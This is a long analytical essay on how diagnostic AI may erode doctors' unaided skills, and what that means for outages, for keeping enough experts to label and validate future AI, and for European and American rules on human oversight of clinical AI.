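An AI can also fail on a common disease if the equipment or the patient differs from its training data. In the earlier examples of the portable X-ray machine and the changed overhead lighting, the tumours and polyps were ordinary. Paragi gives a chatbot example in which a cardiologist asks about a drug combination that regulators approved eight months ago. The chatbot gives a confident answer with good references, but the answer relies on trials from before the approval and omits two safety warnings that came out later.

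Sometimes a hospital knows in advance which cases its AI may read poorly. If the developers trained it only on adults' scans, for example, the hospital can have some doctors read children's scans without it. Those doctors stay in practice by doing their jobs, and it does no harm if their colleagues who read adults' scans with AI become rusty at reading children's.

Gaps in an AI's competence are more dangerous when nobody knows about them. Huang and colleagues warn that an AI can seem competent while performing poorly for groups of patients who were scarce in its training data. The hospital has no reason to send these patients to a practised doctor, so whoever is using the AI must notice that its answers have become odd.

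A doctor has some advantages here. She may know that the machine arrived last week, or that the patient recently came from a country with different diseases. She can also say that she has never seen anything like this and ask for help, which OpenEvidence never did in the pilot. But a radiologist who has never used the portable machine may misread its images too, and the first patients with a new virus puzzle their doctors as well as the software. In these cases a doctor needs to know well what normal looks like and be ready to doubt the AI. She can keep some of that ability while using the AI every day, provided she looks at the images herself.

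### When the AI is missing

An outage can leave doctors without AI. In Cognitive World's *Deskilling Healthcare*, the management scholar Tom Davenport recalls one at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital system whose computer network failed on 13 November 2002 and stayed down for four days. Staff couldn't open electronic records, order tests electronically or use any decision support. They kept going with a few old modems and some old paper forms. John Halamka, who ran the hospital's information technology, concluded that hospitals need plans for continuing without their computers. Davenport asks what such a plan would achieve if the staff had forgotten how to diagnose.

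Nobody had forgotten in 2002, so the episode can't answer his question. It does show that a large hospital can lose its computers for days, and that skill isn't enough when that happens, because even an excellent radiologist can't read a scan she can't open. Unaided skill would help more if only the AI failed, for instance because the vendor's server went down or the processor attached to an endoscope broke.

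An outage today could affect hospitals across the country at once. OpenEvidence claims that more than 40% of American physicians use it daily, according to Paragi. If a tool that widely used went down, hospitals couldn't cover for each other. Paragi adds that doctors adopted it on their own, mostly before their hospitals had reviewed it, so many hospitals may have no plan for working without it.

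Uneven access is probably a bigger problem than outages, because outages are temporary and some hospitals don't have the AI at all. As Robert Wachter pointed out, a doctor who is used to AI may move to one of them. If she does 800 colonoscopies a year there and her unaided detection rate has fallen by six percentage points, she will miss adenomas in 48 patients in whom she would once have found them. That assumes the loss lasts all year, which the Norwegian results give some reason to doubt.

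The hospital that uses AI would have to pay to keep a clinician's diagnostic skills in practice, but the patients who benefit would be at her next hospital. A hospital that considers only its own patients will therefore pay for too little practice.

### Two costs to compare

It is possible to compare the cost of deskilling with the cost of preventing it, at least roughly. Let *h* be a doctor's adenoma detection rate with AI, *s*₀ her unaided rate before she loses skill, and *s*₁ her unaided rate afterwards. If she has to do a share *u* of her colonoscopies without AI, deskilling lowers her overall detection rate by

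*u*(*s*₀ − *s*₁)

The Polish study suggests values of about 28% for *s*₀ and 22% for *s*₁. If the AI is unavailable for 5% of her patients, deskilling lowers her overall detection rate by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 percentage points. That means three in every 1,000 patients go home with adenomas she would have found had she kept her skills.

Now suppose that she prevents this by switching the AI off for practice in an additional share *p* of her colonoscopies. Those patients get her unaided detection rate instead of the higher rate with AI, so practice costs

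*p*(*h* − *s*₀)

If *h* is 34%, which is an illustrative figure and not a measured one, she also loses 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points by practising on 5% of patients. Even if practice preserves her skill completely, she misses exactly as many adenomas while practising as the extra ones she finds when she has no AI. If practice preserves only half of the skill she would have lost, her unaided rate is 25%. She then loses 0.45 points on the patients she practises on and gains 0.15 points on those for whom she has no AI.

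The result depends a lot on how much the AI helps, and published figures vary. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* compared two similar groups of 474 patients at one centre and found detection rates of 35.9% with AI and 26.4% without it. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the rates were 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it, though the improvement was statistically significant only among experts. The table also uses the pooled gain of 8.1 points from the 20 randomised trials mentioned earlier. Its last column gives the share of patients for whom the AI would have to be missing before practice did more good than harm, if deskilling lowers the detection rate by six points and practice prevents all of that loss.

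| Estimate of the AI's benefit | Gain from AI | Cost of practising on 5% of patients | Practice pays off if the AI is missing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figure | 6.0 points | 0.30 points | more than 5.0% |
| Pooled trials | 8.1 points | 0.41 points | more than 6.8% |
| One centre, routine practice | 9.5 points | 0.48 points | more than 7.9% |
| Danish trial | 12.5 points | 0.63 points | more than 10.4% |

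A four-day outage lasts 1.1% of a year, so outages alone would not come close to justifying this much unaided practice on real patients. Such practice becomes harder to justify as the AI becomes more useful, because each patient diagnosed without it loses more.

The Polish study's own figures give a very different result. Budzyń and colleagues recorded a detection rate of 25.3% with AI, lower than the doctors' unaided rate of 28.4% before they began using it. Practising without AI on 5% of patients would then raise the overall detection rate by 0.05 × (28.4 − 25.3), or about 0.16 points. If patients really did better in the practice sessions, the doctors should switch the AI off altogether.

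That conclusion would be rash, because the centres were much busier in the later period. At the two later rates, 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, practising without AI on 5% of patients lowers the overall rate by about 0.15 points. That is half the 0.3 points lost to deskilling if AI is unavailable for 5% of patients, but practice is worthwhile only if it restores the lost skill. The size of the deskilling effect is also uncertain. The study's confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the same 5% outage could lower the overall rate by anything from 0.08 to 0.53 points. Karthikeyan, Delfino and colleagues (2025) add in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the benefit of AI in ordinary practice has been inconsistent, particularly among experienced endoscopists. If they gain little from AI, practising without it would lower their rate only slightly.

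These formulas leave out several things that a hospital should consider. One is that a doctor also gets practice from the patients she has to examine without AI. If the AI is unavailable for 5% of her patients and these are spread through the year, she may not need any extra sessions. She is more likely to be out of practice if she works with AI for eleven months and then without it for eighteen days in a row.

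The formulas also count patients regardless of how doctors divide the cases done without AI. A department of 20 endoscopists could have each of them do 5% of their colonoscopies without AI, or have two of them do half of theirs without it. The harm to patients is the same, but the second arrangement gives the department two well-practiced doctors who could take urgent patients during an outage while routine ones wait. It wouldn't help the other 18 if they moved to a hospital without AI.

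The average loss is only 0.3 points, but it falls entirely on the patients in the practice sessions, each of whom is six points less likely to have an adenoma found. The loss is larger for trainees' patients. In the trial described earlier, trainees' detection rate was 13 points higher with AI, so about 13 of every 100 patients in a trainee's AI-free sessions would go home with an adenoma that she would have found with the software on. Patients in practice sessions at least deserve to know this beforehand.

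Most of the harm may be avoidable. The trainee could work from a screen without the AI's boxes while her supervisor watches a second screen that has them. If she passes a polyp, he gives her a moment to notice it, then points it out before she moves on. She still has to search for herself, and the patient still gets the benefit of the AI. An experienced doctor could do something similar alone if the software showed nothing until she had finished each stretch of bowel, then displayed whatever she had missed. That would lengthen the examination, but *h* − *s*₀ would shrink almost to zero.

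### How pilots stay in practice

Airlines also depend on people who rarely use a skill that they may suddenly need. In an interview with AAMC, Wachter recommends that medicine learn from airlines, whose pilots must pass simulator tests every six months to show that relying on the autopilot hasn't eroded their skills. Mistakes in a simulator don't harm passengers. The practice takes up working hours that the airline pays for, and because every airline has to provide it, none can save money by leaving it to the pilot's next employer.

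How well this preserves manual flying is less clear. Davenport points out that the simulators often run the same automation as the real aircraft, so a pilot may pass without flying much by hand. A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found, consistent with the earlier account of pilots, that manual control had held up better than the mental side of flying. The participants were airline pilots, so they had presumably taken the usual simulator tests, which evidently hadn't maintained their mental skills.

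If medicine copies aviation's simulator checks, it should test whether doctors can still make diagnoses with the AI off. A simulator that checks how smoothly an endoscopist steers the camera could miss a decline in her ability to recognise a flat polyp. At present doctors are closer to private pilots, whom Davenport worries about more because they have no recurrent training while their planes become steadily more automated. Doctors do have continuing education, but he notes that it doesn't generally deal with deskilling.

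The test would also have to be long. Suppose a doctor used to find 80% of the polyps in recorded colonoscopies and now finds 74%. On a test with 50 polyps, she would miss 13 instead of 10, which could easily happen on a bad day even if her skill hadn't declined. Two short tests a year could identify a doctor whose skill had collapsed. To detect a loss as small as the Polish one, a hospital would have to combine results from many doctors or many tests.

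### What medicine has tried

Some hospitals have begun to invest in simulation. Chris Longhurst, the chief clinical and innovation officer at UC San Diego Health, told Rosenbluth that its simulation training may help doctors practise procedures without AI, but he did not report that the training had worked.

Simulator practice also harms patients if doctors are scarce. An endoscopist who does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and practises on 5% of her patients does 50 examinations without AI. On the illustrative figures, three of those patients miss a diagnosis they would have received with AI. If she spends the same hours in a simulator and nobody replaces her, 50 patients have to wait, including 17 whose adenomas she would have found. Simulation is better for patients only if the hospital pays for extra hours or if doctors learn much faster in a simulator than from real work. They may well learn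 faster, because a recording can leave out the easy stretches and show a polyp every minute.

The best recordings for practice depend on what doctors lose by using AI. Rosenbluth mentions a small eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI looked less at the edges of the image. If that habit is the problem, short clips with polyps near the edge would be good practice. Omer Ahmad suggests that doctors may instead lose the stamina for careful looking. In that case, short clips would be nearly useless, and doctors would have to watch whole examinations in which very little happens.

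AI-free sessions have the advantage of being exactly like the real work, but the Polish study casts doubt on whether a few of them would be enough. After the AI arrived, its doctors did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. That is far more practice than most hospitals would tolerate, and unaided detection still fell. Either the fall wasn't a loss of skill, or a great deal of unaided work failed to prevent one. If Romańczyk is right that doctors become less attentive once they are used to the green box, switching between aided and unaided work may even have contributed to the fall.

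The most encouraging result for AI-free sessions comes from the Japanese study described earlier. But all of its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, so we can't tell how they would have done if they had always used it.

The safest way for doctors to stay in practice is to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the AAMC article, Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist at Temple University, recommends this to everyone: "Do the work first, consult AI second." Paragi advises doctors to list the possible diagnoses themselves and then use OpenEvidence to check the list. The patient still gets the AI's opinion, so this should be much safer than practising without AI.

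In the American trial with 70 doctors described earlier, accuracy was ten points lower when the doctors worked without the AI and three points lower when they answered before it did. By that estimate, a doctor could answer first in a third of her cases and lose the same accuracy as she would by working without AI in a tenth of them.

Huang and colleagues compared the same two orders. Five junior specialists made their own diagnosis before reading PULSE's, and their first choice after reading it was right in 47.6% to 56.1% of cases. Three others, who had PULSE's answer from the start, scored between 45.1% and 59.8%. Answering first didn't obviously make the doctors less accurate, although eight are too few to be sure. Those who answered first agreed with PULSE more closely than the others, which is surprising if answering first is meant to protect independent judgement. In the knee-scan study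 in the section on overriding, by contrast, radiologists who had answered first often kept their own mistaken diagnoses.

Both experiments measured accuracy while the AI was available, so they don't show that answering first preserves skill. It plausibly could, since the doctor works through the whole diagnosis herself and finds out at once where the AI disagrees. But she may stop trying once she knows that a better answer is coming in ten seconds. A resident with a full waiting room could type her first guess and click through to the AI's answer.

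A trial could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign doctors who use AI every day to carry on as usual, work without AI on one day in twenty, practise on recordings, or answer before the AI does. After a year, the doctors would all diagnose the same stored cases without AI, and the researchers would compare their scores with those from the start. The researchers should also record how many patients each doctor saw and what she missed, so that hospitals could put measured values into the two formulas. In the meantime, answering first is the easiest measure to justify for still images and written cases, because it does patients little harm even if it doesn't preserve doctors' skills.

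## Who will validate and improve the AI when fewer experts remain

Doctors' diagnoses help developers build and test AI. When a radiologist reports a small tumour in the left lung, she helps her patient and also labels an image that a later program can learn from. If she stops reading scans because an AI reads them, the developers of the next AI will need another source of labels.

### How the loop could close

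Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), describe what might happen once AI diagnoses better than specialists in a field such as radiology. At first, hospitals pay for both the AI and doctors to check it, which raises costs. To save money, they give each doctor more cases, until there is time for little more than a glance at each one, and eventually they stop having doctors check the AI. Malpractice law may push hospitals the same way. Medical students then see few jobs in the field and choose other specialties, and medical schools hire fewer people to teach it.

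When fewer experts remain, most new diagnoses in patients' records come from the AI. Suppose it consistently mistakes an uncommon inflammation of the lung for harmless scarring. The records then describe all of these patients as having scars, and the next version, trained on those records, learns the same mistake. Froomkin and colleagues ask where data suggesting a different diagnosis would come from. Without such data, both the AI and outside observers may fail to detect the error. They call a specialty a "diagnostic monoculture" when it has standardised on a mechanised approach to diagnosis and has little left to compare it with.

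Validating the AI becomes harder if it also chooses the treatment. An AI that always recommends the same drug for a certain cancer produces no data on whether radiation would have worked better. Doctors have a similar problem, since they can't ethically leave patients with deadly diseases untreated for comparison. But they criticise one another's choices.

Froomkin and colleagues worry that nobody could be confident an AI in this position was still good, and that it might stop improving, but they don't claim it must get worse. The chain of events they describe has barely begun. They cite a survey in which fear of AI discouraged Canadian medical students from choosing radiology, but also American figures showing the highest percentage of applicants since 2010. American programmes offered a record number of radiology positions in 2025.

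### Can an old AI train a new one?

A shortage of experts would show up soonest when new equipment arrives. A doctor who can recognise a tumour on an old scan can probably recognise it on a sharper one, but Froomkin and colleagues point out that a program may need a whole new set of labelled images for the sharper scanner, and that it needs new examples if doctors want it to find smaller tumours.

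An old AI can sometimes supply the labels. A clinic could photograph each suspicious mole with its old camera and then its new one, have the old program make a diagnosis from the first photograph, and attach that diagnosis to the second. This requires imaging many patients twice. A second photograph is harmless and a second MRI scan is merely expensive, but a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. Froomkin and colleagues therefore don't think this approach would work in radiology.

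Training the new program on the old program's labels has a drawback even for moles. Suppose 100 patients have melanomas, all visible in the new photographs, but the old program recognises only 80 from its blurrier photographs. The new program then learns from 20 melanomas labelled as harmless, and these are the faint ones that the clinic bought the new camera to find. Because these mistakes follow a pattern, the new program is likely to learn to repeat them.

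### DeLong's reply

The economist Brad DeLong responded to a draft of the article in a short note for Equitable Growth (2018), an American research organisation. He sees no problem yet, because a diagnosis assigns a patient to a category that people have defined, and doctors judge afterwards whether it was correct. He expects trouble only later, when an AI reports that patients with some diagnosis did better under a particular treatment but can't explain why.

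He is right that people define the categories. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which international guidelines redefined in 2016. Programs trained on the old definition perform erratically when researchers test them against the new one. But somebody also has to relabel the old cases to fit a new definition. A computer can do much of this for sepsis, because the new definition relies heavily on measurements of organ function. If experts redefined what counts as a suspicious shadow on an X-ray, people would have to look at the old X-rays again.

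The claim that doctors judge the diagnosis afterwards is weaker, because they seldom check a "normal" result. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the program missed 20 tumours among roughly 9,800 films that it called normal. A hospital that recalled 500 of those patients at random for a CT scan would find about one of the missed tumours. Checking its patients' names against a cancer registry could find more without anyone reading a film, but the results might take years.

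Patient outcomes can also make an accurate AI look inaccurate. Suppose an AI warns that each of 100 patients has a 60% chance of dangerously low blood pressure. Their doctors treat them early, and only 25 develop it. The AI seems to have overestimated the risk, although it may have been right about what would have happened without treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls this a model becoming a victim of its own success. If developers retrain the AI on these patients, it may learn that such cases are fairly safe and stop giving the warning. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* says that researchers still need methods to deal with this.

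The effect could be large. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which a program that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (its ability to recognise patients who would survive) after one retraining. In another scenario, a hospital already using a program to predict kidney injury built a new one to predict deaths. The new program lost 8% to 15% of its specificity because the first had changed patients' outcomes.

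These programs predict what will happen, whereas a diagnosis describes what is already there. A biopsy that correctly found cancer is still correct after the cancer is treated. DeLong's reply therefore works well where a test can establish what the patient had, and less well where doctors have to infer it from how the patient did afterward.

### Which diagnoses need expert readers

How much an AI's future depends on experts is largely a matter of the reference standard its developers use.

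| Reference standard | Experts needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Usually one pathologist per sample | Patients with a "normal" result rarely have one |
| Survival or later illness | Hardly any | Slow, and treatment changes it |
| Later imaging | One reader, often with an easier task | Some patients never return |
| Consensus of a panel | Several for every image | The panel may share a mistake |
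| Routine medical reports | None beyond those who wrote them | Not independent once AI writes the reports |

A shadow that is ambiguous in January may be an obvious tumour by July. A moderately skilled reader can then use the July scan to label the January one correctly, although she couldn't have interpreted it at the time.

C-Path, a program mentioned by Froomkin and colleagues, measures features of breast cancer tissue under the microscope. Its developers compared these measurements with how long the patients lived and found that the tissue surrounding the cancer cells helps to predict survival, which specialists hadn't recognised. Pathologists couldn't have supplied that label, because they didn't know the feature mattered. An AI that learns from outcomes can keep improving with few expert readers, as long as somebody prepares the samples and records the deaths.

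Google developed a program to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. At least seven ophthalmologists graded the photographs used to validate it, and the developers treated the majority opinion as correct. This method works only while there are ophthalmologists who can grade such photographs. It also can't show that the program is better than the panel, because any disagreement with the majority counts as the program's error.

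Checking diagnostic AI against biopsy results seems to require fewer experts, but it shifts the need from radiologists to pathologists. If hospitals also automate pathology, the biopsy finding used to check one AI may come from another. Monteith and colleagues report a concern that pathology will have too few physicians to advance the field and train their successors. A country that wants to let radiologists lose skill should therefore take more care to keep enough skilled pathologists.

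### Labels from ordinary work

Many imaging programs are developed without using patient outcomes or an expert panel. According to *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), developers train chest X-ray programs mostly on labels that software extracts from radiologists' written reports, and often test them on such labels too. Radiologists already write these reports for patient care, so the labels cost developers almost nothing. This supply of labels would shrink first if AI began writing the reports.

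The existing labels aren't very good. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each of two widely used collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. The software that extracted the labels from radiology reports may not be the only cause, since a radiologist writing a report knows why the patient came, while the two reviewers were judging images. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, usually because one saw the disease named on the label and the other saw nothing or couldn't tell.

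AI can help clean up such labels. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to reread 24,434 chest CT reports and compared its conclusions with nearly 440,000 existing labels. The model's conclusions matched the labels 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and sided with the AI in 72. This saves experts a lot of time, since a few people could check a sample instead of rereading every report.

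*GreenRFM* (2026) trains a program on labels that another language model, Doubao, extracted from reports. The program distinguished diseased from healthy scans slightly better than one trained on the official labels (a score of 87.4 against 85.8, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect). But when an expert checked 565 of Doubao's labels, most of the errors were missed findings. The expert agreed with 233 of the 240 findings that Doubao marked as present, while Doubao missed almost a third of the 340 findings that the expert considered present.

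In both studies, the AI extracted its labels from reports that radiologists had written. The studies show that AI can make better use of human diagnoses, which would reduce the number of experts needed, but not that it can do without experts.

### When AI learns from AI

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when human-written reports disappear from the training data. The researchers trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained a new copy on the first model's reports, and repeated this until four generations had been trained on AI-written reports. Each generation was trained on the same real X-rays and started from the same original model, so only the reports could have caused a decline.

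The reports' vocabulary fell from 8,186 different words to 94. The share of reports that read "no acute findings" when the patient had a serious condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. A model tends to write what is most common, so each generation leaves out some of the rare findings in the previous one's reports. If each generation keeps 70% of those findings, 24% remain after four generations.

The details deserve some caution because the figures that He and colleagues report are hard to reconcile. They write that the model's detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but also that the last generation reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images and classified 95% of images as normal. The models were also old by current standards, and no hospital would knowingly train an AI four times in a row only on unchecked AI reports.

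A more realistic hospital would have both human and AI reports. In a separate text-only experiment, He and colleagues found that mixing in real reports slowed the decline, while adding more AI-written reports didn't prevent it. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* describes similar results from other fields. Models reliably deteriorate when developers replace real data with artificial data, but can remain stable when developers add artificial data to the real data instead. Keeping old human diagnoses is therefore an easy precaution. The article also recommends permanently reserving a set of real examples for testing and never training on them.

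In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) proposes storing such material in "Human Vaults", collections of medical records that doctors completed and verified without generative AI. Elsewhere, software would mark every AI-assisted entry so that developers could filter it out. Shih admits that the clinical danger is still speculative, and that busy doctors could end up approving records without properly checking them.

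A vault protects against forgetting, but it can't contain diseases or types of scanner that appeared after its records were made. Shih wants hospitals to keep maintaining the vaults, so some doctors must go on diagnosing without AI. Hospitals could need quite few of them, however, if they diagnose for the vault and no longer for every patient.

### How often, and how many

It is hard to say how often an updated AI needs new expert labels. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that new technology, knowledge and protocols require "costly updating of gold standard data sets", but not how often. The need probably comes in bursts. Froomkin and colleagues cite an average age of 11.4 years for MRI scanners in 2013, so a hospital may go years without a new scanner and then need thousands of new labels at once.

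*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) shows that a small group of specialists can create a test set. Seventeen specialists from ten institutions checked labels that a language model had extracted from reports, with three checking each X-ray. But they saw the suggested labels while looking at the images, so some may have accepted a label they wouldn't have given on their own. Specialists who had lost skill would be even more likely to do this.

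To estimate roughly how many experts a country would need, suppose each AI needs a test set of 5,000 images, three experts read every image without seeing the AI's answer, and each expert reads 100 images a day. One test set then takes 150 days of expert work. The United States had approved 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025, according to Monteith and colleagues. If 1,000 devices each needed a new test set every three years, they would need about 230 full-time experts, fewer than a fifth of the radiologists who could start training in America in a single year.

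Training a new AI from scratch takes more expert time. At the same rate, labelling 200,000 images three times would take one expert about 27 years, so 230 experts could complete eight or nine such projects a year if they did nothing else. All these figures are guesses, and many devices don't read images. But the figures suggest that a large country needs hundreds of skilled readers for validation, rather than tens of thousands.

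### A paid corps

Froomkin and colleagues consider taxing medical AI to pay for a corps of expert radiologists, who would monitor the AI's accuracy, create new training data, do research and respond to medical emergencies. The corps might work at the National Institutes of Health or in teaching hospitals. They think it would cost less than preserving a whole profession, but warn that no market would indicate how large it should be. They prefer a legal requirement that a doctor take a meaningful part in every diagnosis, which would preserve far more experts but cost far more.

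The tax need not be large. The median American radiologist reportedly earned $400,000 in 2015. At that salary, 230 experts would cost $92 million a year. If AI read 100 million scans a year, a tax of about a dollar a scan would pay the salaries, and two dollars would probably cover offices and staff as well.

Developers need expert labels, so they could pay for the experts themselves. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that developers would keep enough doctors on staff between generations of scanners. Developers also have an interest in their own products passing the test, so a publicly funded corps of experts would be a more credible examiner.

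Another way to escape a monoculture is to use several AIs. Weather forecasters combine several models to predict a hurricane's path, and hospitals could compare diagnoses from programs built in different ways. Experts could then review the cases where the programs disagree. But programs trained on the same wrong labels will make the same mistakes, and Froomkin and colleagues expect the high cost of collecting data to leave few competitors. Training each program on different patients would make their mistakes more independent, though probably also more frequent. Using several AIs could make a corps of experts more efficient, but someone would still have to decide which AI was right.

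*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites an editorial that recommends the opposite policy, keeping every operator able to work when the tool is unavailable, wrong or outside its intended use. That policy addresses a different problem from labelling, since experts in a national corps can't help a patient whose hospital loses its AI overnight. For labelling a faint shadow on a scan, 40,000 moderately practised clinicians aren't necessarily the best people. The need for good labels is therefore a weak reason to keep every clinician skilled, even if outages are a stronger one.

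### Keeping the corps in practice

Members of the corps would lose their skills too if they had nothing to do between bursts of labelling. Froomkin and colleagues mention that doctors could shadow the AI, diagnosing the same patients and comparing results. Shadowing does patients little harm, and it produces an audit of the AI and human labels for the next one. At 100 images per working day, a member would read about 22,000 a year.

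Reading many cases isn't enough if members only compare their answers with the AI's or each other's, because they may all start making the same mistake. They should regularly read cases in which a biopsy or later scan has confirmed the diagnosis, and then find out whether they were right. When they disagree with the AI about a current patient, someone should order a further test if it is safe, because both can learn most from these cases.

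Shadowing works best for images. Endoscopists could label recorded colonoscopies, but a recording shows only the parts of the bowel that another doctor chose to examine, so the endoscopists would still have to do real examinations, perhaps with a colleague watching the boxes the AI draws on a second screen. Radiologists might also become too specialised if they spent all day labelling images without meeting a patient or reading a medical history. Part-time posts in teaching hospitals would let them label images and still see patients.

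Recruitment may be the hardest part. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that good doctors would choose to shadow a machine over work that helps patients more immediately. They also cite a study in which robotic surgery gave trainees so little to do that only a minority became competent. A corps can initially hire radiologists who learned to read scans before AI, but later members will need training that includes reading ordinary cases without it. That training takes about a decade, so a health system would have to start it while it still had plenty of people who could teach.

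## What regulators and courts require of the human in charge

Researchers don't yet know how much skill clinicians lose, but lawmakers and regulators have already had to decide who must check an AI's diagnosis. Some rules rely on a clinician who can judge the AI's recommendations, while in a few approvals regulators have let the AI's result stand with no clinician reviewing the case. When a patient is harmed under either arrangement, a court has to decide who was at fault, and it may blame a doctor for missing something she no longer had the skill to see.

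### The competent overseer in European law

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. A medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is true of most diagnostic AI (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*).

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. She must also be able to stop the system, or disregard its output in any particular situation (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the AI, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The hospital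 must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it has become dangerous (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Neither article specifies what the overseer has to be competent at. If it is diagnosis, a hospital whose radiologists can no longer read scans unaided would break the law by using the AI, and would have to retrain them or recruit others. If it is only running the system, a few people who know its limits and follow the audits might be enough.

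The wording gives some support to the more lenient interpretation. When an AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for diagnoses, and it lets the amount of oversight vary with the system's risk and autonomy. System-level oversight could therefore satisfy much of the article. But an overseer who can't tell when to override a particular diagnosis can make little use of the power to do so.

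A hospital that broke the stricter version of the rule would also be hard to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. Article 26 doesn't require hospitals to measure anyone's unaided performance, so a hospital could appoint a radiologist with an excellent certificate from 2015 and never find out how well she can still read scans without AI.

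None of this applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For AI in medical devices, they now begin on 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may also limit particular duties where medical-device law already protects patients equally well.

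The same regulation weakened employers' duty to train staff. They once had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to support that knowledge. Even the old duty would have done little about deskilling, because a doctor can understand how AI fails and still be unable to find a tumour.

### The independent review in American law

In the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on the role of the clinician's judgement. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its current interpretation of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

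Clinical decision support software must meet four criteria to be exempt from FDA regulation as a device. The last, quoted in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Another criterion makes software that analyses images or signals more likely to be regulated, as CITI Program notes, so the exemption matters mostly for programs that work with text. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) confirms that the FDA regulates as a device any software that doesn't meet all four criteria.

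Suppose a program suggests that a tired patient with low sodium has adrenal failure, and displays the sodium result with a link to a guideline. A doctor who knows the disease will ask whether the patient's water tablets could explain the low sodium. A doctor who has let software list her diagnoses for ten years may see the same basis for the recommendation but be unable to review it, and agree because it looks reasonable.

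The exemption doesn't depend on this difference, because the criterion concerns the software's intended use. A program could therefore remain exempt after most of its users had lost the ability to check it, leaving patients with neither a regulator's assessment of the software nor a competent review of its advice. The FDA also became more lenient in one respect in its 2026 guidance. According to Hooper Lundy, it will not enforce the device rules against some programs that offer a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate. A single recommendation does less to prompt a doctor's own thinking than several options would.

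The FDA could take clinicians' skill into account without a new law. National Law Review reports that the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. Like those two factors, a clinician's skill affects whether she can do the review in practice. If the FDA asked developers to show that typical users catch a reasonable share of planted errors, software that failed would count as a device, and its developer would have to show that it was safe without relying on the clinician's review.

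### Approvals that leave out the reviewer

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member in a primary-care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the program interprets the photographs without a clinician. It reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that she should be retested in twelve months.

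Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind the decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American clinics. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training. A specialist reading centre supplied the reference standard, using wider photographs and a scan of the retina that the program didn't receive.

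The researchers set thresholds in advance of 85% for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the program detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, and it gave a usable result for 96.1% of patients. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% threshold.

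About one person in eight with the disease would therefore get a reassuring result. That was acceptable largely because retinopathy usually develops over years, patients are supposed to return in twelve months, and a specialist examines everyone who tests positive. Annual screening protects patients less than it seems to, because someone whose damage is hard to photograph this year may be missed again next year, and some patients won't return.

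Many people with diabetes would have no eye examination without AI. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young patients to either an AI examination during their diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred. The trial counted completed examinations, so it is evidence of better access but provides little evidence of how often the program misses disease in ordinary use. The FDA has since cleared competing programs for the same task.

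Deskilling is hardly a concern in this case. Primary-care doctors seldom knew how to grade retinal photographs, so few have that skill to lose, and eye specialists keep theirs by examining the patients the program refers.

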